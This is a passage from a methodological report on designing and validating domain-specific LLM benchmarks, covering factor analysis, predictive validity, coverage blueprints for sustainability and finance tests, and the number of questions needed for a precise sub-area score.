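- Terminal-Bench has tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line.
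- τ³-Banking has banking procedures that take several steps.
- τ²-Bench has conversations in which a model uses tools to help a simulated customer.

The other eight include GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and tests of coding, physics and following instructions. On 6 July 2026, 96 model configurations had scores on all twelve. A configuration is a model at one reasoning setting, so a model can appear more than once.

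Zhu first tested whether the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own. One general factor dominated, and release date accounted for about half of the variation in models' scores on it. Zhu therefore removed the trend over time from every benchmark and repeated the analysis. Parallel analysis still supported only one factor, so the work benchmarks did not form a separate factor in this test.

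When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four work benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one. But even this looser analysis doesn't cleanly separate work from knowledge, because AA-Omniscience, which tests stored facts, had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than τ³-Banking (0.54) or τ²-Bench (0.50).

The second test was about prediction:

1. Zhu set one work benchmark aside.
2. A program summarised each model's results on the other eleven benchmarks in two ways, as a single average and as scores on three factors.
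3. Using four fifths of the models, the program fitted one formula to predict the missing score from the average and another to predict it from the three factors.
4. It tested both formulas on the remaining fifth, and repeated the process until every model had been in the test group once.

The program computed the factors from the training models alone, so the test models couldn't influence them. The table shows how much the mean squared error fell when the three factors replaced the average. Scores are on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.

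| Benchmark set aside | Reduction in error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.028 | 0.001 to 0.056 |
| τ³-Banking | 0.056 | 0.008 to 0.103 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.038 | −0.011 to 0.086 |
| All four | 0.037 | 0.019 to 0.055 |

The average already accounted for 77% of the variation in the work scores. The three factors accounted for 81%, and the error fell by about a sixth. The result was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. The three factors also reduced the error on the other eight benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. A single average therefore seems to lose information about most of the benchmarks, not just those that imitate work.

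These results come from ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small. With two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by a series of cut-offs, the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression from the average alone, and 96 models may be too few for them. Still, Zhu's original plan didn't specify which method to use, so the positive result depends partly on a choice made later.

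The two tests give different results mainly because their standards differ. To count as separate, a second factor had to be stronger than those found in tables of random numbers. With 96 models, that threshold was 1.57, and the second factor in the original scores reached only 0.91. The prediction test required only a small, consistent improvement. A modest pattern shared by a few benchmarks can improve predictions without being strong enough to count as a factor.

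The prediction test also used scores on three of the work benchmarks to predict scores on the fourth. If Terminal-Bench and GDPval both depend on skill in long tasks, scores on one will help predict scores on the other. Zhu notes that withholding all four at once would be a stricter test.

Zhu suggests that anyone building a new benchmark run both tests. A benchmark that passes both measures a separate ability, and one that passes neither only measures models' general progress again. One that passes only the prediction test measures something that other benchmarks also measure but a single average misses.

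This protocol can reject a good domain benchmark, as Zhu acknowledges. If a leaderboard has only one benchmark of sustainability knowledge, no other benchmark on it can help predict the part of the score that is unique to sustainability. The benchmark could then fail both of the protocol's tests because it measures something new. Including several sustainability benchmarks from different makers would give the protocol a fairer chance of detecting a separate ability.

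Zhu's results also provide little evidence about knowledge in fields such as finance, because success on the four work benchmarks depends heavily on planning, using tools and finishing long tasks. A similar study of knowledge would need a leaderboard with several tests each for finance, law and sustainability.

### Does the domain score predict performance at work?

A domain score could pass every statistical test and still have little practical use, for instance because it reflects skill with an unusual question format. The most direct check is whether using the domain score predicts how well models do the actual work better than using the general score alone.

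*Subscores and Validity* (Haberman, 2008) shows that this improvement has a limit. Suppose the general score accounts for 60% of the variation in the quality of models' work. Adding the domain score can't raise that share by more than the reliability of the models' deviations from their expected domain scores. In the earlier example with a true correlation of 0.95, that reliability is only about 0.25, because most of the deviations are due to chance. The domain score could therefore raise the share from 60% to at most about 85%, and would probably raise it much less. With a true correlation of 0.80, the reliability is about 0.56.

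*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) compares GDPval, which has 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, with its own benchmarks for 43 of those occupations. In the role of a worker in each occupation, GPT-5-mini wrote prompts that might be sent to a chatbot, and GPT-5.2 checked that the prompts were realistic and answerable. Ten models then answered 50 prompts per occupation, and a language model judged their answers against those of o3-mini.

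Models' ranks on an occupation's benchmark had an average correlation of 0.67 with their ranks on GDPval's tasks for the same occupation. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as existing general benchmarks did, and Wan and colleagues report that seven of nine results were statistically significant. They estimate that the prompts for the new benchmarks cost less than $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval's tasks.

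This is the right kind of evidence, but with ten models, an observed rank correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Averaging over 43 occupations reduces this uncertainty less than it might seem, because the same ten models appear in all of them.

The advantage over general benchmarks may also come from the kind of task, because the new benchmarks and GDPval both ask for open-ended work, while many general benchmarks use exam questions. A sharper test would check whether the benchmark for accountants predicts performance on GDPval's accounting tasks better than the benchmark for nurses does. If both predict it equally well, accounting knowledge doesn't explain the advantage.

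Another result suggests that these benchmarks depend little on stored knowledge. Wan and colleagues also used real users' prompts to build benchmarks for 143 work activities. Of the 37 activities with a clear leader, gpt-oss-120b led in 35, though it had answered few factual questions correctly on AA-Omniscience. The team had removed prompts that couldn't be answered from the context provided, so a model could do well without knowing many facts. Such a test might not reveal a gap in knowledge of reporting rules.

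ORQA is closer to a knowledge test, and its rankings also closely match those on work tasks. Krishnan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.90 with GDPval across five models, and 0.92 with a version run by Artificial Analysis across eleven. With five models, a correlation of 0.90 means that the rankings differ only in the order of two adjacent models. But Krishnan and colleagues don't compare ORQA's predictions with those of a general benchmark. Zhu's simple average already predicted work scores well, so a general score might have predicted them as well as ORQA did.

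GDPval is also an imperfect substitute for real work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on the benchmark while the economic effects of AI remained muted. One reason is that benchmark tasks have to be cleaner and more self-contained than real work.

A study of sustainability reporting could use a more direct measure. Researchers could give 30 models the same company's records and ask each to draft the emissions section of the company's report. Experienced auditors would then grade the drafts without knowing which model wrote them. If sustainability benchmark scores predicted the auditors' grades no better than general benchmark scores did, a low sustainability score would be a poor reason to reject a model for this work. If adding the sustainability scores improved the predictions, buyers would have a reason to consider both scores.

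## How should coverage of a domain's sub-areas be planned and checked?

A sustainability benchmark with no questions about child labour would reveal nothing about a model's knowledge of that topic, even if its scores predicted auditors' grades well. A test has content validity when its questions represent the whole field it is meant to cover. Without content validity, a domain score is hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores 80% on climate questions and 50% on questions about workers. It will average 77% if climate questions make up 90% of the benchmark and worker questions the rest, but 68% if climate questions make up only 60%. Only the lower score might look like a gap, even though the model's knowledge is the same in both cases.

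### How professional exams choose their mix

Exam boards in professions such as nursing and accounting usually begin with a practice analysis, a survey in which practitioners rate each task by how often they do it and how much harm a mistake would cause. The board then turns the ratings into weights, which it can do in several ways. In the invented example below, each task's weight is the product of its two ratings divided by the sum of all the products, 50.

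| Task | Frequency (1–5) | Harm (1–5) | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating emissions | 4 | 5 | 20 | 40% |
| Deciding which topics to report | 3 | 5 | 15 | 30% |
| Reporting on child labour in the supply chain | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20% |
| Compiling the index of disclosures | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10% |

Compiling the index is the most frequent task but gets the lowest weight, because mistakes in it do little harm. If the board had asked only about frequency, the index would have received more than twice the weight of child labour.

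The board then draws up a blueprint before anyone writes questions. The blueprint is a table of how many questions each sub-area and each kind of task will get. Many boards publish the weights. The CFA Institute, for example, gives ethics 15–20% of its Level I exam.

Once the questions exist, experts rate them. In 1975, the psychologist C. H. Lawshe proposed asking each expert on a panel whether the knowledge that a question tests is essential to the job. If e of N experts answer yes, the content validity ratio is

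ratio = (e − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if all the experts call the question essential, 0 if half do and −1 if none do. If eight out of ten do, it is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. If all ten experts answered by tossing a coin, at least eight would call the question essential 5.5% of the time, and at least nine would 1.1% of the time. A cautious board with a panel of ten would therefore ask for at least nine.

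Lawshe's ratio applies only to questions that someone has written. A panel could rate every question in a benchmark essential without noticing that child labour is missing, so the blueprint has to come first. As a second check, experts can place each finished question in the blueprint without seeing its label. If they place a question meant to test labour rights under general reading comprehension, it isn't providing the coverage its writer intended.

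### A draft blueprint for sustainability reporting

The blueprint below is for a test of 200 questions. The numbers are only illustrative, since real ones would need a practice analysis.

| Sub-area | Know a rule | Apply it to a case | Calculate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report, and on which topics | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Greenhouse gas emissions | 8 | 12 | 20 | 40 |
| Climate risks and targets | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
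| Water, waste and biodiversity | 8 | 10 | 7 | 25 |
| Workers and human rights | 10 | 15 | 5 | 30 |
| Governance and business conduct | 8 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Two sub-areas combined | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 52 | 99 | 49 | 200 |

Each broad row needs a list of required topics. Otherwise, all 30 questions on workers and human rights could be about workplace accidents. The columns matter because a model may be able to state a rule but not use it. They also keep comparisons between sub-areas fair. If most emissions questions required calculation and most governance questions required recall, a lower score on emissions might only mean the model is bad at arithmetic.

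The last row covers combinations of sub-areas that general benchmarks are likely to miss. For example, a question might describe a mining company that closes a coal mine early to meet its emissions target and lays off 300 people, then ask what the company must disclose about the target and about the workers. Such questions belong in their own row because counting them under both climate and workers would let one mistake lower two scores.

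A low score on this row may reflect mistakes in the separate areas rather than difficulty combining them. If a model answers 80% of climate questions and 80% of worker questions correctly, and its mistakes in the two areas are unrelated, it would score 64% on combined questions even with no special difficulty in combining. To find such a difficulty, test makers can also ask about each part separately and look for cases where the model gets both parts right but the combination wrong.

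Adversarial filtering can distort the mix of sub-areas set by a test's blueprint. It removes more questions from the sub-areas where the filtering model does best, so the mix shifts towards that model's weaknesses. Test makers who filter should replace each removed question with another from the same cell of the blueprint table.

### Where can the list of sub-areas come from?

Many benchmark builders choose their material without first listing the sub-areas it should cover. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that only about half came with any evidence of construct validity, and that 27% relied on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material was easy to get. Old exam papers are a typical source. Maths exams designed to be taken without a calculator use numbers that are easy to work with, so a model that scores well on them may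 not do as well on problems with harder numbers.

Standards documents are an obvious starting point for sustainability, and ESGenius uses them. They list the topics companies must report on, in the terms professionals use. But standard-setters divide the field for their own purposes, and their documents overlap. A list of sub-areas built from them also leaves out skills that no standard describes, such as judging whether a supplier's data is believable.

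Textbooks offer a ready-made structure for planning coverage. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) introduced FLAME, a system that writes questions from textbooks. It treats a book's parts as broad areas and its chapters as narrower "competencies", such as "Taxes and Capital Structure". When several books overlap, an expert merges their lists, which takes only a few hours.

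The drawback is that textbook chapters reflect how people teach a subject. FLAME aims for the same number of questions per chapter, so a chapter's weight doesn't depend on how much practitioners use it. Textbooks also go out of date, and FLAME's questions on personal finance, including income tax planning, come from one book published in 2012. A field as new as sustainability reporting may have no textbook that covers the current rules.

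Practice guidelines are closer to the work. *Automated Benchmark Generation from Domain Guidelines Informed by Bloom's Taxonomy* starts from recommended practices, such as beginning each class by revisiting students' earlier predictions. A language model writes a short scenario in which someone fails to follow the practice, without naming it. The test-taker has to identify the practice from a list. Each scenario yields four questions, one for each of four levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of mental tasks that educators have used since the 1950s:

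- *Remember* asks which practice the scenario violates.
- *Understand* asks which practice best explains why the problem arose.
- *Apply* asks which practice to use next time.
- *Analyze* asks which practice fits best, with pros and cons listed for each option.

Models sometimes did better at the *Analyze* level than at the *Remember* level, which would be odd in people. But the *Remember* question requires more than recall, because the model must first work out what went wrong in the scenario. The pros and cons in the *Analyze* version may also give away the answer. The labels don't guarantee that the four versions test different depths of thinking, so anyone who uses Bloom's levels as blueprint columns should have experts check the labels.

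The same project shows that a large benchmark can have narrow coverage. Its teaching test has 20,000 questions, but they all come from 36 practices in one book, about 556 questions per practice. The caregiving test comes from a guide to stroke recovery, so a good score is little evidence that a model can advise someone whose parent has dementia. The team also dropped ten of the 62 caregiving practices, many of them about patients' mental state, because they seemed too risky to write scenarios about. It lost six of the 42 teaching practices because no scenario for them passed the automatic checks. Benchmark makers should report such losses, because the practices that are hardest to write questions about may also be the hardest to follow.

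A fourth option is to start from what organisations do. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, matched 452 existing benchmarks to 41 work activities from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and matched those activities to 38 business domains from a banking industry body. A bank could then look up how models compare in, say, payments or customer management.

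Because the lists existed before the benchmarks were sorted, they show which activities have no public benchmark. Only 24 of the 41 activities have one. Some of the other 17, such as driving vehicles, hardly matter for a language model, but others, such as resolving conflicts and negotiating, clearly could. Hudson also found that few models have scores on specialist tests of regulation and compliance, and recommends treating the scores in those domains as weak evidence.

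The activity scores are less useful for finding gaps in knowledge. Hudson's scheme counts a benchmark of factual recall as evidence about "Evaluating Information to Determine Compliance with Standards", so a model could score well on that activity without being asked anything about banking rules. The average benchmark counts towards almost four activities, so scores for different activities are more alike than they would be if each activity had its own questions.

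Hudson's weights also differ from a blueprint's. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the top models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark rated 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054. A new compliance test that few developers have run will therefore get little weight, however important compliance is to the bank.

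For sustainability reporting, it probably makes sense to combine these approaches, taking the topics from the standards and using a practice analysis to set the weights and add tasks that the standards omit.

### Counting ESGenius's questions

ESGenius lists how many questions came from each of its 231 documents, so readers can check its coverage without seeing the questions. Its seven sources include the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which wrote recommendations on how companies should report climate risks, and CDP, which runs questionnaires that companies use to disclose environmental data. Another source is the standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board (IFRS/ISSB).

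| Source | Pages | Questions | Questions per 100 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 10,582 | 117 | 1.1 |
| GRI | 1,826 | 201 | 11.0 |
| SASB | 1,864 | 236 | 12.7 |
| IFRS/ISSB | 1,866 | 238 | 12.8 |
| TCFD | 728 | 123 | 16.9 |
| CDP | 1,987 | 185 | 9.3 |
| Sustainable Development Goals | 735 | 37 | 5.0 |

The questions add up to 1,137, one more than the stated total, but this makes no practical difference.

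Entropy can summarise how evenly the questions are spread across sources. If p is the share of questions from one source, the entropy H is the sum of −p ln p over all sources, and e^H is the effective number of sources. This number would be 7 if every source supplied the same number of questions and 1 if a single source supplied them all. For ESGenius it is 6.3, so the spread looks very even.

But some of the seven sources overlap, so they aren't seven separate sub-areas. The ISSB has taken over SASB's standards, and it built its climate standard on the TCFD's recommendations and its industry guidance on SASB's work. If these three sources are counted as one, that combined source supplies 53% of the questions, and the effective number of sources falls to 3.6 out of 5. ESGenius also uses the ISSB's industry guidance twice, once as a single long document (33 questions) and once as 68 separate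 volumes (120 questions).

The questions look even less evenly spread when sorted by topic. At least 448 of them, or 39%, come from documents about climate change or climate disclosures. GRI's 17 standards on social topics together supply 25, fewer than the 32 from the TCFD's 2023 status report alone. Six of the 25 are about health and safety, and four are about security practices such as the use of guards. Eleven of the standards, including those on discrimination, forced labour and the rights of indigenous peoples, have one question each, and the two on child labour and training have none.

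ESGenius has well over these 25 social questions, but the exact number can't be worked out from the published counts. Another 46 questions come from a document that combines the GRI standards. If those were spread in proportion to the length of each standard, about 17 would be on social topics and one on child labour, though there would be an almost 40% chance that none was on child labour. Some SASB questions are also about workers, such as the one on recordable injuries at chemical companies.

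Entropy wouldn't have revealed the problem even with the right categories, because it measures how evenly questions are spread, not whether there are enough of them. A benchmark with exactly one question per topic would get a perfect score. For the 25 questions on the 17 social standards, the effective number is 11.7, which seems fairly good even though most of the topics have at most one question.

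In total, nine documents have no questions. The Qwen Max filter may be partly responsible. If Qwen Max did well on questions about the child labour standard, the filter could have removed all of them. The benchmark would then omit a topic on which at least one model is strong, and so understate models' knowledge of the field. The expert reviewers could also have removed these questions.

Labelling every question by topic would settle most of this, and would take one person about 19 hours at a minute per question. A second person should label the same questions independently, because many could fit under more than one topic. Their disagreements would show where the list of topics is unclear.

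If the mix of questions doesn't match the blueprint, researchers can partly correct for it by averaging the sub-area scores using the blueprint's weights. Weighting can't help with a sub-area that has no questions, and when a sub-area has only one or two, the total depends heavily on those few answers.

### Automated checks

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking for Domain-Specific LLMs*, describe a method called Comp-Comp, short for comprehensiveness and compactness. It aims to cover all of a field's source texts with as few redundant questions as possible. It works like this:

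1. A program turns every passage and every question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings become nearby points in space.
2. It estimates how densely the passages and the questions are packed around each point.
3. It takes the logarithm of the passage density divided by the question density. A high value marks a gap, where there is a lot of source text but few questions.
4. A language model or a template produces new questions from the passages in the gaps.

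For example, if passages have a density of 0.02 around a point and questions have a density of 0.005 there, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. Equal densities would give a logarithm of 0.

To keep the source texts compact, the program adds a new batch only if the correlation between its density and that of the texts already accepted is below 0.05, so that the batch adds mostly new material. Chen and colleagues report that this removed 68% of redundant entries compared with unfiltered web pages.

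Comp-Comp would probably detect that ESGenius has no questions from the child labour standard, because the standard's passages would have no questions near them. But it uses the amount of text as a measure of importance. On ESGenius's documents, more than half of the questions would have to come from the IPCC's reports, and the industry guidance would need extra questions if both copies stayed in the collection. Comp-Comp also can't detect a topic that is missing from the source texts, such as the European Union's reporting rules.

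PolyBench is an extreme case of this last problem. Chen and colleagues present it as a benchmark for the academic domain, but they built it from one university's records and discussions, and 56% of its 24,883 questions come from information about staff. It may cover those records very well, but that is no reason to think it covers academic life elsewhere.

Removing redundancy can also leave too few questions in a sub-area. Two questions about the same rule may look redundant, but a sub-area score based on one question is nearly worthless. A benchmark should avoid near-copies but keep several different questions on each topic.

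*BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) lets users check coverage of a particular use, such as "writing a function in Go". The user types in the use, and the tool searches about 70,000 questions from more than 20 collections of benchmarks. A language model first writes three sample questions for that use, because people describe what they want in different words from those in test questions. The tool then finds the existing questions closest in meaning to the samples, and another model removes the irrelevant ones. A search takes about five seconds.

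The searches revealed very uneven coverage of closely related skills. When the team searched for questions on writing functions in Python, 87% of the results were relevant, compared with 29% for Java and 10% for Go. These are percentages of a short list of results, not counts of all the relevant questions, but they suggest that a high score for "programming" may mostly reflect skill in Python. The team found the same trends with a simple keyword search, which makes it less likely that the search method caused them.

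The relevance ratings came from a model, and they didn't always match people's ratings. Ten practitioners rated results on a scale from 0 to 1. Their average was close to the model's for a set of new uses (0.70 versus 0.67), but much lower for uses that already had a dedicated benchmark (0.58 versus 0.88). The practitioners also agreed only weakly with one another, differing mostly over whether a result was fully or partly relevant. If a search finds nothing on a topic, it is worth trying other wordings before concluding that no benchmark covers it.

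Diddee and colleagues also found that models can rank very differently on different types of questions about the same topic. Models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism came close to last when asked to complete a passage about it. This evidence is limited because it comes from only eight models, but it supports including task types as well as topics in a blueprint.

A benchmark maker could run a search like this for every row of a blueprint before writing any questions. If existing benchmarks already have good questions on emissions but none on child labour, the new questions should focus on child labour.

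### How even are the finance benchmarks?

Islam and colleagues used FLAME's list of competencies to check three existing finance benchmarks: xFinBench, FinanceMath and BizBench. GPT-5 mini assigned each question to an area and then to a competency within it, and experts reviewed a sample of the assignments. The team then divided the entropy by its maximum, so 1 means a perfectly even spread. The table gives the results for corporate finance and the effective number of competencies calculated from them.

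| Benchmark | Corporate finance questions | Evenness | Effective number, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 685 | 0.997 | 19.8 |
| xFinBench | 537 | 0.845 | 12.6 |
| BizBench | 387 | 0.613 | 6.3 |
| FinanceMath | 106 | 0.601 | 6.1 |

In personal finance, FLAME scored 0.96 and the other three scored between 0.67 and 0.74.

One could object that FLAME is bound to win a comparison based on its own chapters. An invented example shows how large this advantage can be. Two benchmarks, P and Q, have 100 questions each. P divides the field into emissions, water, labour and governance. Q divides it into direct emissions, emissions from purchased energy, supply-chain emissions and everything else.

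| | Direct emissions | Purchased energy | Supply chain | Water | Labour | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Q | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 |

Each benchmark has an effective number of 4 out of 4 sub-areas on its own makers' list and 2.3 on the other team's list. Either team could therefore publish a table that makes its benchmark look far more comprehensive than its rival.

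The objection is therefore valid for the ranking. FLAME's near-perfect evenness mostly confirms that the program worked as its makers intended. FinanceMath and BizBench focus on calculation and were not designed to follow a corporate finance textbook. A fairer comparison would use a list that none of the four teams wrote, such as the syllabus of a professional exam.

Despite this objection, the mapping is still a good way to find missing topics, though it is a poor way to decide which benchmark is best. If a benchmark has no questions on how taxes affect a company's borrowing, that gap exists no matter who drew up the list. Whether it matters depends on whether the benchmark's users care about the topic.

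Evenness is also the wrong target if some sub-areas matter more than others. In the earlier practice analysis, the weights were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. A benchmark with 25% of its questions on each task would be even, but it would differ from those weights by 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points. Half the sum of these differences is 20, so a fifth of the questions would have to move to another task to match the plan. This figure is easy to calculate for any benchmark with a blueprint and is more informative than entropy.

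FLAME departs from representative coverage in another way, by keeping only hard questions that require applying, analysing, evaluating or creating something. It excludes easy and medium questions because models answered them too well for the results to separate the models. This helps rank models, but FLAME can't show whether a model knows the basic definitions in a chapter, and a low score doesn't imply that it doesn't know them.

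### Are FLAME's questions correct?

To avoid wrong answers, FLAME has Gemini 3.1 Pro write a chain of reasoning steps based on a chapter, then a question that the chain answers. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step, which is easier than solving the problem from scratch. The 1,854 questions, 970 of them on machine learning, cost $515 in model fees.

An expert in each field then solved a sample of the problems, spending about 24 minutes per problem. In random samples, the experts found errors in the answer key for 3 of 100 machine learning questions, none of 80 in corporate finance and none of 22 in personal finance. They also checked 88 questions that Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, where errors in the key should be more common, and found 2 more.

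Islam and colleagues conclude that FLAME has fewer errors than MMLU, where about 6.5% of questions are flawed. They found no errors in 80 corporate finance questions, which would be unlikely if the true rate were above about 4%, so the conclusion is well supported for that sub-area. It isn't well supported for personal finance, because finding no errors in 22 questions is compatible with a rate of up to about 13%. The MMLU figure also counts unclear questions as well as wrong answers. Still, these checks are better than those most generated benchmarks receive.

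### What do the profiles of 12 models show?

The main benefit of planned coverage is a separate score for each sub-area. FLAME tested 12 models and reports their scores on every competency. The table shows ten of the models' scores on three personal finance topics, each with 18 or 19 questions. Each question has five options, so guessing would score 20%.

| Model | Debt and mortgages | Life insurance | Portfolio diversification |
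|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84% | 83% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 84% | 83% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 50% | 95% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 6% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 0% | 22% | 89% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14B | 0% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 84% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 37% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 32% | 22% | 37% |

Taken at face value, these results suggest that Qwen3-8B is good at building portfolios but knows nothing about mortgages or life insurance.

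A lack of knowledge can't explain scores of zero, though. A model that guessed would get all 37 questions on debt and life insurance wrong only about once in 4,000 attempts, but two models did. The Gemma models, which are weaker on portfolios, scored at or above chance on both topics. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models usually reason at length before they answer, and questions about mortgages and life insurance often require long calculations. These models may have run out of space before answering, as QwQ probably did on ESGenius.

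The settings may have made this worse. Islam and colleagues set output randomness to zero where possible to make the results reproducible. The developers of Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 advise against this because it can make the models repeat themselves endlessly. A count of replies without a readable answer would show whether this happened, and might also explain why GPT-5.4 did so much worse than the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same two topics.

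The profiles are more believable where no such pattern appears. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79% on the 29 corporate finance questions about estimating the cost of capital from comparable investments, although it made only about 20 errors across all 685 questions. The low score could reflect a real weakness, or faulty or ambiguous questions. Gemini also wrote the questions, which may have helped or hurt its score.

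FLAME defines difficulty as the best model's error rate and reports 32% for corporate finance, but Gemini's scores imply an error rate of about 3%. The reported figure is close to the error rate of Qwen3-32B, the best of the openly downloadable models. The corporate finance questions are therefore hard for small open models, but the best model in the study answers nearly all of them correctly, so they can reveal few gaps in the strongest models.

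## How many questions does each sub-area need?

FLAME has 18 questions on life insurance. A model that would answer 65% of all possible life insurance questions correctly could plausibly score from 43% to 87% on those 18, so the benchmark gives only a very rough estimate of how well a model knows the topic.

### How precise is a sub-area score?

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends publishing a standard error beside every score. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If intervals were calculated this way from many different samples of questions, about 95 in 100 should contain the model's true score.

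| Questions | Margin around a score of 65% |
|---|---|
| 1,136 (all of ESGenius) | ±3 points |
| 200 | ±7 points |
| 100 | ±9 points |
| 25 | ±19 points |

The 30 questions on workers and human rights in the draft blueprint would give a margin of ±17 points.

For small tests, even these margins are too narrow. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the formula gives a margin of zero, however short the test.

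Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which includes every possible true score that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that true score. *Multi-Model Synthetic Training for Mission-Critical Small Language Models* (2025) reports a model that answered all seven questions of one type correctly, which gives a Wilson interval of 65% to 100%. With only one question, the interval is 21% to 100% if the answer is right and 0% to 79% if it is wrong, so one question is almost no evidence of how well a model knows a sub-area.

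Asking each question several times makes a score somewhat more precise, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. In one of Miller's examples, asking each question four times halves the variance, as much as doubling the number of questions would. But more repeats could never cut the variance in that example by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions the builder happened to write.

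### How many questions can reveal a ten-point shortfall?

Suppose a field requires a score of 65% and a model's true score in one sub-area is 55%. The builder wants the test to have an 80% chance of detecting this shortfall, which statisticians call its power. The builder accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when the true score is exactly 65%.

To count as different from 65%, the observed score must be at least 1.96 standard errors away. If the true score were exactly 1.96 standard errors below 65%, the observed score would fall below that line only half the time. For 80% power, the true score has to be another 0.84 standard errors lower, or 2.80 in total. Setting the shortfall d equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for the number of questions gives

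n = 2.80² × p(1 − p) / d² = 7.84 × 0.65 × 0.35 / 0.10² ≈ 180

Because d is squared, detecting a five-point shortfall takes about 720 questions, but a 20-point shortfall takes only about 45.

Other comparisons need different numbers. In each row below, the difference to detect is ten points, between scores of about 65% and 55%.

| Comparison | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| One sub-area against a fixed 65% | 180 |
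| One model in two sub-areas | 370 in each |
| Two models in one sub-area, on different questions | 370 for each model |
| Two models in one sub-area, on the same questions | About 175 |

Comparing two sub-areas takes twice as many questions in each because both scores are uncertain. Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because hard questions tend to lower both scores and much of the luck cancels out. The size of the reduction depends on how often the models succeed and fail on the same questions. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 comparisons between small open models and found that sharing questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. The last row of the table uses this figure.

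One sub-area's questions may be harder than the other's, so a better test is whether the model falls further behind a second model in labour rights than in climate science. If both models answer all the questions, detecting a ten-point difference between these two gaps takes about 340 questions in each sub-area, assuming the same saving.

Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that requires 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models. That figure contains an arithmetic error, and the example's stated assumptions give about 730. But the example assumes that each score is the probability a model assigns to the right answer. If each model instead gives one answer per question, marked right or wrong, the example requires about 3,600 questions.

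### Questions from the same document

These calculations assume that questions are independent, but questions from the same document usually aren't. A model tends to get most questions about a reporting standard right if it learned the standard well, and most of them wrong if it never saw it. Ten questions about one standard therefore provide less information than one question about each of ten standards.

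The design effect measures the loss. If each document supplies m questions, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same document, the variance of the score grows by a factor of

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a sub-area has 40 questions, ten from each of four documents, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 40 questions are equivalent to about 14 independent ones. The margin around a score of 65% grows from ±15 points to ±25. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of questions from one document would be equivalent to only five independent questions (1/ρ).

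Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for such clusters. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the corrected standard error was three times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect directly by drawing many samples of 100 maths problems from a larger set. The problems were made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. When each problem came from a different template, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across samples. With ten problems from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time.

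Variations on a template are unusually alike, with a ρ of about 0.74. Qiu found a typical ρ of only 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. Questions about the same reporting standard probably fall between these values, but a benchmark builder would have to measure this.

A test with few documents can't estimate ρ well by itself, because it gives too little information about how scores vary between documents. Qiu therefore calculates ρ from other models' earlier results. On the programming tasks, three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect for a typical new one. ESGenius's published question-by-question results would allow the same calculation.

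The correction matters most when the chosen documents represent a much larger set. If a sub-area has only five standards and the test draws questions from all five in the right proportions, the choice of documents adds no uncertainty.

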